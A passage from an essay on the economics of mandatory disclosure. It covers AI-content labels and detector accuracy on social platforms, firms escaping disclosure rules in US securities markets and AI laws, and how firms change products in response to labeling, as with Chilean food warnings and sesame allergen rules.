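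A creator whose post loses reach can become eligible for recommendation again by adding the label. The penalty for a single post is quite small, because the creator can leave the label off, see whether Meta notices, and add it later, losing only the reach in between. The rule for repeat offenders is a stronger deterrent, at least for accounts that depend on recommendations.

Either rule works only if Meta finds the content. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its content decisions, found that Meta added its standard AI label to video only when users disclosed AI use or when a case reached its policy team. The Board judged this inadequate given how much AI content there is and how fast it spreads. It was also concerned by reports that Meta labeled only some of what its own AI tools produced. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave an item up without a "High Risk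 AI" label and asked Meta to apply such labels much more often (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*).

A platform can also reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use. In August 2026, Instagram promised that profiles featuring an AI-generated person would keep their reach if they added the label, and warned that unlabeled ones could lose recommendations, according to Net Influencer, a news site about the creator economy. The label will still put off some viewers, but Instagram's algorithm will not reduce a profile's reach for using it.

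Snapchat took the opposite approach that month and made fully AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, its short-video feed (Gupta 2026, *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*). This may well reduce how much AI video people see, but it gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a creator's audience would keep 80% of its valuation after disclosure, but the platform halves the reach of any video it knows to be AI. The creator then keeps only 40%, which is below the 54% cutoff, and switches from disclosing to concealing despite a penalty of 0.2.

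Stiffer enforcement does not always produce more disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if buyers later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, can make the seller disclose less often. This can happen, for example, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no estimate, which makes withholding the estimate more attractive. Platforms don't compensate viewers, but strict enforcement could have a similar effect if it leads viewers to trust unlabeled posts more.

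### Why a platform's best penalty can fall to zero

Wu and colleagues also ask which penalty a profit-seeking platform would choose. The platform earns a commission on engagement. Penalties raise engagement by pushing some creators whose audiences dislike AI back to handmade work, but they lower it by pushing other creators to label work that would have done better without a label.

The table uses the same values as before and changes only the quality of AI work. It also assumes, as Wu and colleagues do, that creators are spread evenly across all values of f.

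| AI quality (human work = 1) | Best penalty for the platform | Make work by hand | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.6 | 0.31 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI work is only as good as human work, the platform sets a penalty just large enough to stop concealment. When AI work is 1.6 times as good, the platform tolerates some concealment, because a penalty that stopped it would also drive away AI work that attracts viewers. When AI work is twice as good, hidden AI work is worth 0.8 on average even if viewers reject everything they know to be AI, which is not much less than the 1 that handmade work brings. A penalty of 0.31 would send only 3% of creators back to handmade work, so the platform does better with no penalty, and 77% of creators hide their use of AI.

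Wu and colleagues' results imply that whenever the best penalty is zero, a platform free to choose would earn more by dropping its disclosure rule and relying on its detector to label what it finds. With the costs in the example, it would require disclosure only while AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range, nobody uses AI. So if AI work becomes much better than human work, we should expect a platform that requires disclosure only because a law demands it to set no penalty.

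Such a platform would also have little reason to improve its detector. At a quality of 2, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% would cut its profit by about 7%, because more of the AI work that people enjoy would carry a label.

These results depend on counting a fooled viewer as revenue without subtracting any harm. If hidden AI work goes undetected, viewers enjoy it at full value and the platform collects its commission. That is reasonable for a landscape photograph but not for the fake video of the finance minister, so a regulator shouldn't adopt the penalty that is best for the platform. Platforms also worry about advertisers and lawmakers, which may be why Meta tightened its penalties in December 2026 even though AI images and video had been improving quickly. One company's decision is weak evidence against the model, but it shows that the penalty need not fall as AI improves.

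### Actors with little to lose

A penalty deters only if the actor would bear it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell calls someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full amount they owe. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell shows that when people must pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that level people take more care the more they own.

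Labeling penalties work the same way. An anonymous content studio with €20,000 in the bank could lose only €20,000, even though the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million. If the regulator had a 1% chance of finding the studio, its expected loss would be €200, and raising the maximum fine to €150 million would not change that.

On a platform, people who hide AI use risk losing their accounts. A creator with two million followers can lose a lot of future income this way, but someone who opened an account this morning to post the minister's video loses almost nothing. Suppose the account is worth 0.05 and the video is worth 1. The platform can then take at most 0.05, whatever penalty its rules state. With a 60% detection rate, concealing is worth 0.37 and disclosing is worth nothing.

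Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates people who cannot pay from people who cannot be found, two groups that earlier writers often treated as one. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose hiding AI use is worth $2,000 to someone. If that person has only $1,000, no fine will deter them, even if detection is certain. If they are rich but have a 1% chance of getting caught, a $5,000 fine costs them only $50 on average. A fine above $200,000 would deter them in principle, but courts might find it absurd for a missing label, so improving detection would be more sensible.

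Shavell considers several remedies. Prison can deter people who have no money, but not those whom the police can't identify. A minimum-asset requirement would keep out judgment-proof actors, which for a platform might mean letting only established accounts post realistic AI video. Shavell objects that this also excludes people who could cover the harm they are likely to cause, though not the worst they might cause. Here, those people would be honest newcomers. Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has assets and some control over the actor, which for online content would most obviously be the platform.

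Wu and colleagues do not model actors with aims such as starting a bank run. The creators in their model differ in how audiences react to AI, but they all sell content and bear the penalty in full.

### What honest labeling does to the posts that remain

Suppose that out of 100 posts, people made 65 without AI, 30 are harmless AI posts such as cartoons and product pictures, and five are deceptive AI posts. Most of the harmless AI users lose little by labeling their posts, so 27 of the 30 carry a label, while none of the deceptive posts do.

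| | All 100 posts | 27 labeled posts | 73 unlabeled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without AI | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Harmless AI | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Deceptive AI | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Share that is AI | 35% | 100% | 11% |
| Share that is deceptive | 5% | 0% | 6.8% |

As in the earlier example of 100 videos, the label now marks honest users of AI. The AI share of unlabeled posts has fallen from 35% to 11%, but the deceptive share has risen from 5% to 6.8%. This is adverse selection again, now because harmless AI users have left the unlabeled group.

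Wu and colleagues measure transparency as one minus the probability that an AI item appears without a label, and they prove that a disclosure rule always increases it. In this example, the rule raises it from 65% to 92% before any detector runs. The measure counts an unlabeled cartoon cat the same as an unlabeled fake finance minister, so it can rise a lot even if no deceptive post is labeled.

A platform might try to find the hidden AI posts by running a detector on the 73 posts that carry no label. If the detector is right about 90% of AI posts and 90% of human ones, it flags, on average, 7.2 of the eight AI posts and 6.5 of the 65 human posts. Only 53% of its flags are right, and only a third are on deceptive posts. Before anyone used labels, 83% of the same detector's flags would have been right. The share fell because honest users labeled most of the AI posts it would have flagged correctly,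 while the 6.5 false alarms remain.

An accuracy of 90% is optimistic for current detectors. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. The ten detectors built specifically to classify images caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The best detector overall was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, which caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images that users of X had flagged in Community Notes, the platform's crowd-written corrections. Those detectors caught 41% to 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% to 31% of the real ones.

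The table applies some of these error rates to the 73 unlabeled posts, treating them all as images.

| Detector | AI posts caught, of 8 | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 65 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector, 90% accurate on both | 7.2 | 6.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 4.8 | 1.0 | 82% |
| Average visual detector, from Yu and colleagues | 2.2 | 7.5 | 23% |
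| GPT-5-mini, from *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 4.4 | 9.8 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B, from *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 5.6 | 20.2 | 22% |

Gemini catches fewer AI posts than the imaginary detector, but its flags are far more reliable because it rarely flags a human creator's post. When AI posts are scarce, the false alarm rate matters more than the share caught. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the real images in *The Synthetic Media Shift* had all appeared in misleading posts, which may make them harder to classify than the credited press photographs that Yu and colleagues used. Newer and larger models may do better than any of these.

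Detectors also become less effective over time. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, the specialized detector RINE caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Running several detectors together may not help much, since Yu and colleagues found that at least three quarters of their detectors mistook the same 37% of AI images for real.

Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is equally accurate on AI and human work. At an accuracy of 0.6, it wrongly flags 40% of human work, or 26 of the 65 human posts. This does no harm in the model because every wrongly accused creator wins a free appeal. If appeals always failed, a penalty of 0.67 would make human creators lose 0.27 each on average, more than a quarter of what their work is worth, not counting harm to their reputations. A platform that wanted to limit these losses would choose a smaller penalty or a detector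 that flags fewer posts, and either would make hiding AI use more attractive.

Deceivers can also make their images harder to detect. Some general-purpose models rely partly on the text and platform marks around an image. Of 126 AI images with such surroundings, Gemini caught 78% in their original form and 60% after the researchers cropped the surroundings out. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 62% to 34%. Small edits to real photographs are also hard to detect. In one case that Yu and colleagues include, someone used AI to erase two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. Most of the detectors missed edits like this, even when they correctly identified the original as real. Honest creators have no reason to crop out clues, so a faker's chance of being caught is probably lower than a benchmark average.

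### When labels separate honest users from deceivers

Labels separate harmless from deceptive AI use fairly easily. This requires most harmless users to prefer labeling their AI use to hiding it, which a platform can encourage by not demoting labeled work. Deceivers will avoid the label because it would ruin the deception. A viewer who sees a label can relax, but the viewer who needs help is looking at an unlabeled post.

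Making the absence of a label reassuring is much harder. Deceivers must expect to lose more by hiding AI use than the deception is worth to them. If β is the chance of detection, the penalty must be at least (1 − β)/β times that value, and they must have that much to lose. Few would respond by adding a label. The rest would give up or switch to real footage with false captions, which AI labels don't cover.

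If the penalty can't deter deceivers, the platform has to find their posts among the human ones with very few false alarms. A detector that catches 60% of AI posts can wrongly flag no more than about one human post in 120 if 90% of its flags on the 73 unlabeled posts are to be correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly flagged about one in 64. The limit gets stricter as more honest users label their posts. If all 30 harmless AI users did so, only five AI posts would remain among 70 unlabeled ones, and the limit would be about one human post in 195.

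## Firms that leave the reach of a disclosure rule

A platform can punish a creator only as long as the creator wants to stay on it. Many firms that dislike a disclosure rule can go where it doesn't apply, which is simpler than breaking it and usually legal. The damage to the rule depends on how much of the exit readers can see. The best evidence comes from American stock markets, where thousands of companies have left the reach of disclosure rules and economists have share prices from before and after.

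### What a departure tells readers

Suppose a law makes the six developers that scored 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test publish their scores. Publishing costs a developer 15, and moving to a market that the law doesn't reach costs it 12 in lost customers. Readers see who has moved and value each mover at the movers' average score. If the developers at 0 and 20 both moved, readers would value each at 10, leaving each with −2 after the cost of moving. The developer at 20 is left with 5 if it stays and publishes, so it stays. The developer at 0 loses 15 by staying and 12 by leaving, so it leaves, and readers can infer its exact score because it is the only one that left. When publishing cost 15 and silence was free, these two developers could both stay silent, so a costly way out gives readers more information than a free one.

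Now suppose that three small developers, which the law never covered, already sell in the unregulated market. Readers expect a score of 50 from each and can't tell them from the developers that moved there to avoid publishing. If the developers at 0 and 20 move, readers value all five at 34. A mover then ends up with 22, so the developer at 20 now moves too. Readers overrate both movers and lower their valuation of the three small developers from 50 to 34, even though those developers did nothing.

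### The firms that left the Bulletin Board

The OTC Bulletin Board was an electronic service that showed prices for shares not listed on a major exchange. Until 1999, a small company could appear on it without filing accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), a new rule, phased in by June 2000, removed companies that failed to file, but they could move to another service, such as the Pink Sheets, that did not require filing.

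*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) follows the companies through the change. More than 2,600 of them, 76% of the market segment, ended up on the Pink Sheets, which implies that only about 800 in the segment filed. The table shows what happened to each group's share value and liquidity (how quickly and cheaply investors can trade a share). Liquidity is a useful measure because traders who fear the other side knows more offer worse prices or don't trade.

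| Companies | Liquidity | Share value |
|---|---|---|
| Already filing before the rule | Rose, and stayed higher | Rose around the rule's announcement dates |
| Started filing in order to stay | Rose | Fell |
| Moved to the Pink Sheets | Fell | Fell |

The gain in the first row is surprising because those companies changed nothing. One explanation is that the Bulletin Board's reputation improved, and theirs with it, once thousands of companies that published no accounts had left. This is the reverse of adverse selection, because the departures raised the average quality of the group. The gain is measured against small Nasdaq companies, so it is only as reliable as that comparison.

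The second row suggests that filing cost these companies more than it brought them, even though their shares became easier to trade. Much of the cost of preparing accounts is the same for a tiny company as for a mid-sized one, so many of the companies that left were probably too small for filing to be worth the expense. A move to the Pink Sheets was therefore weak evidence of anything shady.

Michael Molitor, a law professor, argued in *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006) that the rule had achieved little. He counted over 3,000 companies removed from the Bulletin Board. Most of them went on trading in a largely unregulated market, so he argued that the rule had swept potential fraud "under the rug". Information about these companies was hard to find and rarely reached investors before they bought. He proposed a standard warning to anyone investing in a company that doesn't report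 to the SEC.

Traders as a group do seem to know what the different markets mean. *The Twilight Zone* (Brüggemann, Kaul and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 10,000 American stocks traded outside the main exchanges. In 2010, more than half of the domestic ones came from issuers not registered with the SEC. A later summary by the same researchers on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) reports that shares get harder to trade, and sudden crashes more likely, from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets to the Grey Market, where no broker publicly quotes a price. Disclosure requirements get weaker in the same order. Companies that filed with the SEC or had an entry in a standard investors' manual did better than others. These findings don't fully answer Molitor, because prices can be right on average even when a retiree who buys a Pink Sheets stock on a friend's tip doesn't know what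 the name implies.

In 2007 the operator of the Pink Sheets began sorting its companies into tiers by how much they disclosed. *Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity* describes the resulting change in liquidity. Share prices had already moved in the same direction around a key date before the tiers were released, so some investors saw the change coming. In 2021 the SEC stopped brokers from publicly quoting companies that publish no current information. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. 'pink sheets' in shakeup* explains that until then, a broker could rely on a check that another broker had made years earlier. Olshan, a law firm, put the number of companies affected at more than 2,000, about 16% of those traded over the counter. They moved to the Expert Market, where shareholders find it harder to buy and sell. The operator had already labeled this group "No Information", so investors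 who checked could tell which companies were in it.

### Companies that go dark

Larger companies can leave too. An American public company could stop reporting to the SEC if it had fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 and under $10 million in assets for three years. Holders of record are the names on the company's books, and a bank that holds shares for thousands of customers counts as one. A company with thousands of shareholders could therefore qualify. A company with slightly too many holders of record could reduce the number by merging its shares into fewer, larger ones and buying out anyone left with a fraction of a share. After filing a form, it no longer had to report to the SEC, but its shares continued to trade. People in finance call this going dark.

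Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004. About 300 did so in 2003 and 2004, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to report on their internal accounting controls. Leuz and colleagues attribute about ten extra departures a month to the Act, after controlling for stock market conditions. Monthly departures fell after the SEC extended the compliance deadline in February 2004.

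Share prices fell by an average of 9.9% over the eleven trading days around the news that a company was going dark. Managers usually said they were saving money, but if that were the only reason, the drop would be odd, because the saving should benefit shareholders. Leuz and colleagues offer two explanations. A company that can't afford to report may be in worse shape than investors had realized, in which case going dark only reveals the bad news sooner. Alternatively, the people who control the company may want less scrutiny so that they can keep their jobs or pay themselves more.

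Both explanations seem to be true, for different companies. Those that went dark were smaller, more distressed and growing more slowly than similar companies that kept reporting, which fits the first explanation. But they also had fewer independent directors and were less likely to have institutional investors. Companies were more likely to leave if they had a lot of spare cash and few places to invest it, since this is the cash insiders can most easily take for themselves. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure raised the probability of leaving by 36%. After Sarbanes-Oxley, spare cash became a stronger predictor of leaving and distress a weaker one.

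Few of the companies disclosed anything voluntarily afterwards, even on their own websites, where posting accounts costs next to nothing. This is the strongest evidence against the official reason. Differences in state law also count against it. Fifteen states require companies incorporated there to send shareholders financial statements, and another 26 require it on request. Nine, including Delaware, require nothing, and 167 of the 484 were Delaware companies. Companies in states with some requirement were less likely to go dark, although the state rules are cheap to follow. Some insiders seem to have wanted to leave the SEC's reach only if they could then disclose nothing.

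Outsiders often can't tell which explanation applies to a particular company. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* describes Niagara Corp., a steel manufacturer that announced in April 2004 that it was going dark, minutes after reporting healthy increases in sales and earnings. A shareholder could read the move as thrift or as a warning. The 10% drop is an average over both kinds of company, so share prices probably fell too far for the thrifty ones and not far enough for the rest.

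Going private differs from going dark because a small group buys out the other shareholders, usually at a premium, and public trading stops. Leuz and colleagues found that share prices rose for the 436 companies that went private in the same years. Both groups stopped reporting, but only the companies that went dark left outside shareholders holding shares in a business they could no longer follow. Those shareholders got some information from the price drop on the day of the announcement, but learned very little after that.

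### Staying just below the threshold

A company can also avoid a rule by staying too small for it. The audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley came to apply only to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that line and estimated in 2010 that the requirement raised audit fees by 86%, or about $530,000 for the average company in the sample. That is 0.7% of $75 million every year, which gives a company just below the line a good reason to stay there.

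Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman showed in 2009 that companies with a reason to stay under the size threshold invested less, paid out more cash and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. These companies also published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Bad news keeps down a company's share price, and with it the company's measured size, so the threshold distorted the disclosures of companies that the requirement didn't cover. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later found companies bunching just below several thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimated from how far companies went to stay below these thresholds that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company 4.1% of its market value.

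Readers can rarely see this kind of avoidance in a particular company. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies would normally have between $70 million and $75 million of shares held by outsiders, but 130 do. A researcher can tell that about 30 are holding that value down, but an investor looking at one of the 130 knows only that there is a 23% chance it is one of them. By contrast, investors could see when a company moved to the Pink Sheets.

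### What departures do to the evidence on mandates

Exit also makes it harder to tell whether a disclosure rule works. Congress first imposed disclosure on exchange-traded companies in 1933 and 1934, and early economists doubted that it had helped. In 1964, George Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the change and found little difference in their returns relative to the market. George Benston found that many companies had published accounts before the law required it, and he found little sign that those accounts had been fraudulent. Defenders of the law pointed out that returns on new issues varied less afterwards, and Gregg Jarrell found in 1981 that registered bonds defaulted less often. The defenders took this to mean that investors could now judge risk better.

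But over the same period, risky bonds moved out of the public market as companies sold more of them privately to a few large investors. If eight of ten bonds have a 5% chance of default and the other two have a 30% chance, the average is 10%. If the two risky issuers switch to private sales, the average among registered bonds falls to 5%, though no bond has become safer. Similarly, the average behavior of firms covered by a rule, including AI developers, improves when the worst firms leave, even if no firm behaves better.

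Later research got around some of this by comparing similar companies that a rule did and didn't affect. In 1964 Congress extended disclosure to large companies traded over the counter. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared them with companies of similar size on the main exchanges that already had to disclose. The newly covered companies earned large extra returns between the time when the law was proposed and the time when it took effect, and none afterwards. Their profits rose too. Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders. (Why firms might behave better under a rule is the subject of the next section.)

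Robert Battalio and colleagues questioned this result in 2011, arguing that most of these companies already had to send certified accounts to their shareholders, so the law may have changed less than it seems. A higher share price also isn't necessarily a gain for society, because it could come from insiders no longer being able to take as much for themselves, which would benefit ordinary shareholders at the insiders' expense.

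I find the 2016 study by Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz the most convincing of the group because the two European directives it examines, on insider trading and company reporting, took effect at different times in different countries.

Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the rules from other events in any one year. Christensen, Hail and Leuz estimated that liquidity rose by about 10%. It rose more in countries with a strong record of enforcing securities law, so the same directives widened the differences in liquidity between European markets.

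Enforcement also affects how to interpret exit. If a regulator does nothing about missing or sloppy accounts, a company has no reason to leave, since it can stay and ignore the rule. A wave of departures like the one after Sarbanes-Oxley is a sign that companies expected the new duties to be enforced. If no companies leave, the rule might be well designed and cheap to follow, or it might not be enforced.

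### Selling the dirty plant

Instead of leaving, a company can move the activity that makes it look bad. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied American companies that sold polluting plants. Their data cover 888 sales of industrial plants, such as refineries, chemical plants and steelworks, from 2000 onwards. They matched these sales to the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of the pollution each plant emits (Gies College of Business, 2025).

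Companies tended to sell polluting plants after an environmental incident put them under pressure. The buyers faced less pressure, and many were the seller's suppliers, customers or joint venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sale. The seller, meanwhile, promoted its environmental policies on its next calls with investors, received better ESG ratings (scores for environmental, social and governance performance) and spent less on compliance. In their research brief, Duchin and colleagues add that most of these patterns appear only when the plant pollutes, so they probably don't result from factory sales in general.

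The figures can mislead. For example, a company might own one plant that emits 90 tonnes a year and another that emits 10. If it sells the first to a business partner that no agency rates, its emissions fall by 90% and its rating improves, but the people who live next to the plant breathe the same air as before.

The company does emit less, so the rating isn't exactly false, but it misleads an investor who takes it as a sign that total pollution has fallen. The plant remained covered by the federal disclosure rule. The inventory tracks plants regardless of who owns them, so Duchin and colleagues could trace the emissions after the sale. Anyone could have done the same by looking up the plant, but raters and investors looked up the company.

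This is the main difference from the Bulletin Board. Buyers could see that a company was on the Pink Sheets, and they paid less for its shares. When a company sold a dirty plant, people kept watching the company, which looked better than before, while few watched the plant's new owner. Exit informs people when they can see that what they are judging has moved to a less regulated place, but it misleads them when they keep watching the seller and lose track of what it sold.

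### Thresholds and withheld models in AI

AI laws have thresholds like the ones that small listed companies avoid crossing. The heavier duties of California's SB 53, for example, begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Few developers are likely to stay below the threshold on purpose. Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost about 0.7% of the value of the shares held by outsiders. If SB 53's heavier duties cost the same percentage of revenue, a developer at the threshold would pay about $3.5 million a year, and a frontier developer wouldn't turn customers away to save that. Clustering just below the threshold would also be hard to study, since only a handful of developers are near it.

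Firms that fall below the threshold without trying are more of a problem. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars of investors' money on training and sells nothing would have been large under New York's original test, which counted spending on computing power. Under the revenue test that replaced it, the laboratory counts as small, although its model is no less dangerous. California's legislature, by contrast, widened its content rule by dropping the user threshold for generators.

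SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with its affiliates', so a big company couldn't avoid the law's heavier duties by having a subsidiary train its model, but it might by paying an independent startup to do so. The startup would publish the basic transparency report, without the catastrophic risk assessments required of large developers, and the big company would sell access to the model. The big company's own safety documents would still look complete.

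A developer can also keep a product out of a market. Meta released the Llama 4 family of models in April 2025, and its acceptable use policy doesn't give people who live in the European Union, or companies based there, a license to the versions that handle images. Europeans can read this restriction in the terms, but they can't learn much about safety from it because the policy gives no reason. Meta may have been concerned about European privacy law rather than a duty to disclose. The restriction exempts people who use products that others have built on the models, so Europeans can still end up using them.

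## Disclosure that changes what firms do

A firm that can't escape a disclosure rule can still avoid publishing a bad fact by changing the product or practice behind it. A cereal maker that faces a "high in sugar" label can take out some sugar. The rule then helps even people who never look at the label, because they eat the new recipe too.

Disclosure can change what a firm does even if few people read it. Suppose a cereal earns its maker $1 million a year, 10% of its buyers would notice a sugar warning label, and half of those would switch to another brand. Carrying the label would cost the maker $50,000 a year. If a recipe that avoids the label costs less than that, the maker will switch to it, and the 90% of buyers who would have missed the label will also eat less sugar. A regulator, a journalist or the firm's own chief executive can also push the firm to change after seeing a bad figure.

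The same incentive can go wrong, because a firm gains from improving the published figure even if nothing else improves. Economists have studied both the good and bad effects in food, restaurants, pollution and surgery. In each case, the hard part is working out what would have happened without the rule.

### Warning labels in Chile

In June 2016, Chile began requiring warning labels on the front of packaged foods that exceed set levels of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) compared sales of labeled and unlabeled breakfast cereals in the same stores before and after the law, using purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of labeled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabeled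 ones, and the gap lasted until the data end in early 2018.

That figure overstates how many shoppers gave up labeled cereal, because the comparison group gained the customers that the labeled group lost. If two kinds of cereal each sell 100 boxes and 15 buyers switch from one to the other, sales become 85 and 115, which is a relative drop of 26%.

Shoppers reacted most when the label surprised them. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal without seeing labels. They ranked cereals fairly well by sugar but poorly by calories. Sales of labeled cereals that people had thought were low in calories fell about 40% relative to unlabeled ones and didn't recover. Sales of labeled cereals that people already thought were high in calories only dipped, and the dip faded after six months.

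Manufacturers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were no longer above it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also fell below it. The average sugar content of cereal, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5%.

Barahona and colleagues estimated what this was worth using a model of shoppers and firms. If firms had done nothing, the labels would have given consumers a benefit equal to 1.1% of their cereal spending. When firms can change both prices and recipes, the gain is 70% larger. The model assumes that a new recipe tastes the same as the old one, so the gain would be smaller if people miss the sugar.

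The model also shows that the best limit for a label is stricter than the most informative one, which is the limit that best separates healthy cereals from unhealthy ones. Shoppers learn less from a stricter limit, but firms have a stronger reason to improve their recipes. In the model, the stricter limit cuts sugar intake by a further 38% and raises consumers' gains by 20%.

The label becomes less informative over time as manufacturers bring products just under the limit. A cereal that goes from 360 to 349 kilocalories loses its label but has hardly changed. Interviews in Chile suggest that shoppers didn't realize manufacturers were doing this.

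Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to all the food that Walmart sold in Chile. Customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar after the law, partly because they chose differently and partly because recipes changed. Manufacturers reformulated virtually every yogurt that had been over the limits, but only 5% of the cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. A single limit for all solid food also can't suit every category. In categories that made up 59% of spending, either virtually every product had a label or none did, so the labels didn't help shoppers choose between brands.

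The weakness of the 9% figure is that it compares the same customers before and after the law, with no unaffected group for comparison. The law also banned schools from selling labeled food and banned advertising it to children under 14, so the change can't all be credited to the labels.

Survey data from shops fit the purchase data. According to *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, the share of products over at least one of the law's limits fell from 51% before the law to 44% in early 2017. But none of the four labels covers sweeteners, and *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* reports that manufacturers replaced some or all of the sugar in many foods with sweeteners. More than half of 1,489 products on sale in Santiago contained at least one, as did almost every juice powder aimed at children. Parents who want to avoid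 both sugar and sweeteners may now have less choice.

### Calorie counts

Trials of calorie labels usually can't detect a change in recipes, because the researchers add labels to a menu without changing the food. *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review by Cochrane, which combines medical and health studies, therefore measures how people respond to labels when the food stays the same. It covers 25 studies, all from high-income countries and most from real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets.

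A Cochrane review found that calorie labels have a small effect on what people choose. In 16 randomized studies with 9,850 people, labels reduced the calories in the chosen meal by 1.8%, or 11 kilocalories for a 600-kilocalorie meal. Cochrane has high confidence in this result. Eight studies that measured what people ate found a larger drop, 35 kilocalories for the same meal, but most were short laboratory studies, and Cochrane has low confidence in their result. The review didn't assess how the food industry responds.

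England's experience looks similar. Since April 2022, restaurants, takeaways and other food outlets with at least 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* notes that earlier work in England found no evidence that customers bought or ate fewer calories afterwards. Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025) ask in the subtitle of *Calorie labelling regulations in England* whether the result is "menu change not behaviour change". If so, a study of customers alone would miss most of the rule's effect.

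### Sesame in the bread

Firms can also respond by adding the thing they have to disclose. Since January 2023, American food labels have had to declare sesame, as they already did milk, peanuts and six other allergens. The law was meant to make shopping safer for people with sesame allergies, but the Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* (2022) reported that Olive Garden, Wendy's, Chick-fil-A and several bread makers were adding sesame to products that had never contained it.

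Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, explain why it made sense for bakers to add sesame. Sesame seeds and flour spread easily through a bakery, and a firm that sells a contaminated loaf without declaring sesame may face a recall or a lawsuit. A "may contain sesame" warning doesn't fully protect the firm, because it must still follow good manufacturing practice. If the baker puts a little sesame flour in the dough and lists it, the label is accurate and the firm no longer risks a recall or lawsuit over undeclared sesame.

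About 0.23% of American consumers are allergic to sesame. A bakery with $10 million in annual bun sales would lose about $23,000 a year if all of them stopped buying, or $92,000 if each one shops for a household of four. Keeping a production line free of sesame could easily cost more, so adding sesame to the buns can make financial sense.

Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues searched a federal database of ingredient lists for changes between 2017 and 2024. Manufacturers added sesame to 240 products and removed it from 182. More than 95% of the products that ever contained sesame contained it throughout. Breads and buns made up nearly 70% of the additions but only 30% of the removals, so roughly three breads or buns gained sesame for each one that lost it. Sesame flour, which shoppers can neither see nor easily taste in a loaf, accounted for a fifth of the additions and 1% of the removals.

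The study has no comparison group, such as an allergen whose rules didn't change, so it can't rule out other reasons for some of the changes. The law is still the likely cause, since 59% of the additions came in 2023. Califf (2023), then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), confirmed in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* that some manufacturers were deliberately adding sesame and that this was legal. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, asked the FDA to stop the practice, and the agency declined, according to CSPI's *FDA misses opportunity to prevent food manufacturers from adding sesame*.

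Shoppers with sesame allergies can now trust bread labels more, but they have fewer breads to choose from. The rule penalized undeclared sesame but not declared sesame, and sesame allergy is too rare for lost sales to offset the incentive to declare it. The incentive was different for sugar in Chile, where a "high in sugar" label put off a large share of customers.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

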